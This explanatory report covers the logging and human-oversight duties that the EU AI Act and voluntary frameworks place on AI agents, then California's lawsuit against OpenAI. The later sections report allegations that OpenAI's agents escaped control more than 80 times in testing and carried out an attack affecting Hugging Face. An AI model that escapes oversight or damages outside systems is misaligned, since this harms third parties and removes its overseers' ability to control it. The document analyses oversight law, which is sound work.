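The main logging and oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act cover "high-risk" AI systems and do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

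The EU postponed these requirements partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's demands are excessive and that the postponement only delayed them.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Most agents count as AI systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because of what it is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit among the high-risk uses.

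An agent's classification can therefore change when its job does. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents. That use may carry few legal duties, but connecting the agent to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants may be a high-risk use. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a high-risk use stays high-risk even if a person approves every decision.

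Collecting supplier prices is not on the high-risk list, but the agent that does it may be a general-purpose product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an agent as high-risk if its provider presented it as suitable for almost anything and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer would not exempt the agent if its advertising promoted such uses. The draft's general principles do not address whether a manufacturer that used such an agent only to collect prices would have to keep logs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

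The Act calls the company that supplies a system under its own name the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both. For high-risk systems, the main duties are:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
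| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Operator | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, suspend it if it may present a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It does not mention an agent's credentials, approvals or spending. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) likewise notes that the Act does not specify a log for an agent's session.

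Researchers disagree about how much Article 12 requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, a record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) reads Article 12 more narrowly and puts more weight on Article 14, which covers human oversight. On that view, a bare log may meet part of the recording duty but still fail to support human oversight.

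The narrower reading fits the text better, since Article 12 concerns events in the system and Article 14 concerns people's ability to supervise it. In practice, both readings lead to a similar record. If an agent rejects a job applicant and a recruiter approves the decision, the log should include both the approval and what the recruiter saw.

Naming a supervisor may not be enough to prove compliance with the EU AI Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises operators to document who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is advice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, not the wording of the Act.

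Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for OpenAI's two Australian cases, which the company discovered within four months. But the European Commission's *Article 26* limits the operator's duty to logs under its control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. If the provider hosts the agent and gives the operator only a summary, the operator may have little to keep. The provider and operator could both meet their duties even if a website that neither controls has the server log showing the damage.

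Article 26 also requires the operator to report a serious incident to the provider and the authorities, but not to the owner of a website that the agent has damaged. Other laws may require the operator to notify the owner.

Article 50's disclosure rule, which has applied since August 2026, covers many more agents. It requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) confirms that this includes agents that are not high-risk. An email from the supplier agent to a salesperson could fall under the rule. The salesperson would learn that an AI was involved, but not which run sent the email or how to stop that run. The rule would not help with the 2 a.m. page loads, because no person was interacting with the agent.

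### Official guidance and voluntary promises

Singapore has published guidance specifically on agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the framework requires agents' actions to be traceable and auditable, but it is not law. The same paper finds that such guidance shares the AI Act's aims and gives little technical detail. Two companies could therefore follow it and keep very different logs.

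In the United States, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary too. It recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in use and plan how to override them or switch them off. It covers AI in general and does not list the fields an agent's log should contain.

In July 2023, seven large companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that their AI systems would undergo internal and external security testing before release. Such tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but they do not record what an agent later does for a customer. The promise also does not cover a small manufacturer that uses one of these companies' models.

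### California's allegations against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's wider testing practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta relies on a state law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. The suit does not depend on a law about agent logs.

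The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That response does not address whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate.

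OpenAI's own timeline supports part of the state's case, since it shows that the company's staff had noticed the message board weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, but in its technical report OpenAI credits its own responders with the discovery.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Without descriptions of the others, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI withheld serious incidents or left out minor ones that affected no one outside the company.

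Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, a state government with subpoena power got few useful records in nearly seven weeks. A small website owner would be much less likely to get them.

The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged conduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI spends on one day of searching its old logs. The court could count violations very differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests and monitors its agents might well cost the company more than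 the penalties.

If the state's argument about misleading promises succeeds, it could also affect operators with no specific duty to keep logs. For example, a manufacturer that assures its suppliers that someone always watches its agent would need to have someone watching at all hours.
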